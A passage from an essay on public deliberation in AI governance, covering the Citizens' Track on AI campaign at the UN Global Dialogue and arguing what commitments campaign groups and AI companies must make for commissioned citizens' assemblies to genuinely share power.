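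In both countries, outside pressure made the authorities hold an assembly, but the authorities wrote its question. Campaigners for an assembly on AI would therefore be wise to push just as hard for control over the question and for a duty on the authorities to act on the answer.

### The Citizens' Track on AI

One campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, already makes public deliberation its main demand. It wants international AI governance to include a permanent place for the public's conclusions. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* traces the campaign to discussions at a research symposium held alongside India's AI summit in early 2026. Connected by Data, which organised the 2023 People's Panel, is its secretariat for now. The campaign lists about 30 supporting organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Ugandan Women in AI.

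According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the campaign's first funding came from the university, the Swiss foreign ministry, the funder AI Collaborative, and the symposium where the idea took shape. Switzerland will host the next big AI summit in 2027, so its support could help the campaign be heard there.

The campaign's first target was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The campaign published a white paper on the opening day. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises its plan as connecting local assemblies to global institutions through "docking points", where officials would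 have to make room for evidence from public deliberation. A case book published with the white paper describes more than 80 exercises in public participation on AI, involving over 200,000 people.

Before the meeting, Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, set out what the campaign wanted from the UN:

- **In 2026:** exhibition space for the results of earlier public dialogues, speaking slots for people who represented them, and video links through which citizens meeting elsewhere could question experts.
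- **For 2027:** a list of questions that need wider public discussion, and an invitation to communities around the world to hold assemblies on them.
- **In later years:** a transnational assembly that could influence the agenda beforehand and speak in the main sessions, with a record of how public input had changed the discussion.

The submission cites a 2025 project for Britain's Department for Education as evidence that officials can use this kind of input. Teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about generative AI. In six weeks, more than 1,000 students gave their views, many stressing their relationships with teachers, and the department changed its standards for AI in schools.

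Under the plan for 2027, diplomats would choose the questions and communities would answer them. Only the later assembly would have a say in the agenda. The campaign also limited its suggestions for the first meeting to what would fit the programme the organisers had already published. Young's activist would have refused, but a new campaign with a few weeks to go probably had no other way to take part.

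The UN has so far mostly given the campaign places to meet rather than commitments. The white paper's launch was an official side event, and another session at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July discussed how to put it into practice. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a summary of that day's events, records that the Dialogue's two co-chairs acknowledged at a different session that they had not yet reached some voices. Discussion groups at that session complained that international meetings on AI had been unclear about how people's contributions affected the results, and wanted to move from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency for affected communities."

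*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an account by the UN's technology office (ODET), lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement: AI's promise and wide effects; the gaps between countries; human rights and the protection of children; and the need for cooperation between governments and other organisations. None of the four mentions citizens' assemblies. The last calls for "multistakeholder engagement", which in practice usually means companies, charities and universities. Even a favourable mention would not have bound any government, because the UN describes these conclusions as the co-chairs' own observations.

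The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the campaign wants hundreds of community assemblies to feed into it. Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) said at the end of July that this had no dedicated budget. In September the campaign scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit that any community could use. A toolkit would make assemblies much cheaper to run, but hundreds of groups reading the same material would share whatever bias it contains. Communities would have more control if they could add their own witnesses and replace the suggested question.

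### Hoping for the right answer

Deliberation in the Citizens' Track is also meant to help a cause. Davies expects it to strengthen the mandate for coordinated action on AI and to "mobilise public support for governance action at all levels". The white paper's summary describes local communities as allies for reform. A 2025 KPMG survey across dozens of countries, cited in Davies's submission, gives grounds for this optimism, since 70% of people considered AI regulation necessary. But an assembly might want fewer rules than the campaigners do. It might even decide that elected governments should handle AI without a citizens' track.

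Many campaigners assume that people who learn what they know will come to agree with them, so they have a reason to fund deliberation, and others are right to be suspicious when they do. The political scientist Carolyn Hendriks has argued that groups with a stake in an issue support citizen deliberation only when they expect to gain from it. Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly on the pace of AI is open to the same suspicion, because they present it as a way to make a slowdown credible.

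A sponsor can expect to win and still run a fair process, just as a defendant who is sure of an acquittal can have a fair trial, as long as somebody else picks the jury and the defendant can't call another trial after losing. But a sponsor of assemblies can often hold another one after losing. Suppose informed opinion is evenly divided on a pause, so that each assembly has about an even chance of backing one. A group that quietly pays for up to three assemblies, and publishes only the first favourable result, has about a seven-in-eight chance of getting an endorsement. The public would be misled even if every assembly were perfectly balanced. A sponsor can prevent this by announcing each assembly before it meets, as medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results.

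### When the sponsor loses

Suppose a group that wants to pause advanced AI development pays for an assembly of 150 people, chosen by lottery, on how fast that development should go. After four weekends, 60 members vote for a pause. The other 90 vote for faster development with safeguards, including independent tests before every release and a public body that can shut down an unsafe system. The group's leaders believe the majority has voted to risk everyone's life.

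Nobody can reasonably require the leaders to change their minds. Parties that lose elections go on arguing for what they believe, and the 90 could be wrong about whether the safeguards would work, which is largely a question of fact. But if the group files the report and carries on as before, its assembly was only an expensive opinion poll. To count as sharing power, the group must have made these promises before the lottery:

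- **An open question.** Members may recommend anything, including faster development, and may rewrite the question.
- **Independent control.** A separate body holds the money, hires the facilitators and chooses the witnesses, some of them on the advice of people who oppose a pause. The group can't stop the assembly once it has begun.
- **Equal publicity.** The group will publish the full result on a fixed date and spend as much on announcing an unwelcome result as a welcome one.
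- **A definite concession.** If the assembly rejects a pause, the group will give something up. For example, it could spend half of its next annual budget on campaigning for the safeguards, or let its own members vote on a new demand.
- **A public answer.** The group will respond to each recommendation with reasons. If it keeps campaigning for a pause, it will admit that its own assembly disagreed.

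Only the concession shares power, since a sponsor could keep all its other promises and still do exactly as it liked. The concession can be partial. Few groups could honestly promise to stop warning people about extinction if an assembly voted 90 to 60 against them, and donors who had paid for a campaign for a pause could fairly complain if they did. A vote of the group's members also lets the volunteers, who were never in the lottery, judge the assembly's reasons for themselves, as Lafont would want.

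If the group broke its promises, Fung's rules would allow others to put pressure on it. The 90 members could take their complaint to the newspapers, and the group would have little basis for objecting.

Suppose that an AI company pays for a similar assembly, and 90 of its 150 members vote to delay training the next model by a year. The company needs to have made the same promises, though they are harder for it to keep. The assembly has to meet before training starts, and its members need to see the company's own safety tests, including those with unfavorable results.

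The concession must be different too. A campaign group that overrides its assembly is still only asking a government to act, while a company that does so exposes other people to the risk the assembly voted against. Half a year's budget for safety research wouldn't make up for that. The company should instead promise that the delay will take effect automatically unless, within, say, 60 days, its board votes to overrule the assembly and publishes its reasons.

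The company will raise the serious objection that a rival would overtake it during the delay, but it knew about its rivals when it commissioned the assembly. It could have promised to wait three months regardless, and another nine if its two closest competitors also waited. Members could then have considered that condition when they voted. If the company mentions its competitors only after losing the vote, people have good reason to think it wanted an endorsement.

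DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz asked whether processes that AI labs commission can ever provide real democratic oversight, or whether they are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". A company would come much closer to answering her question if it put a decision it cared about to an assembly, lost, and then waited the year. Better facilitators and a larger sample would not answer it.
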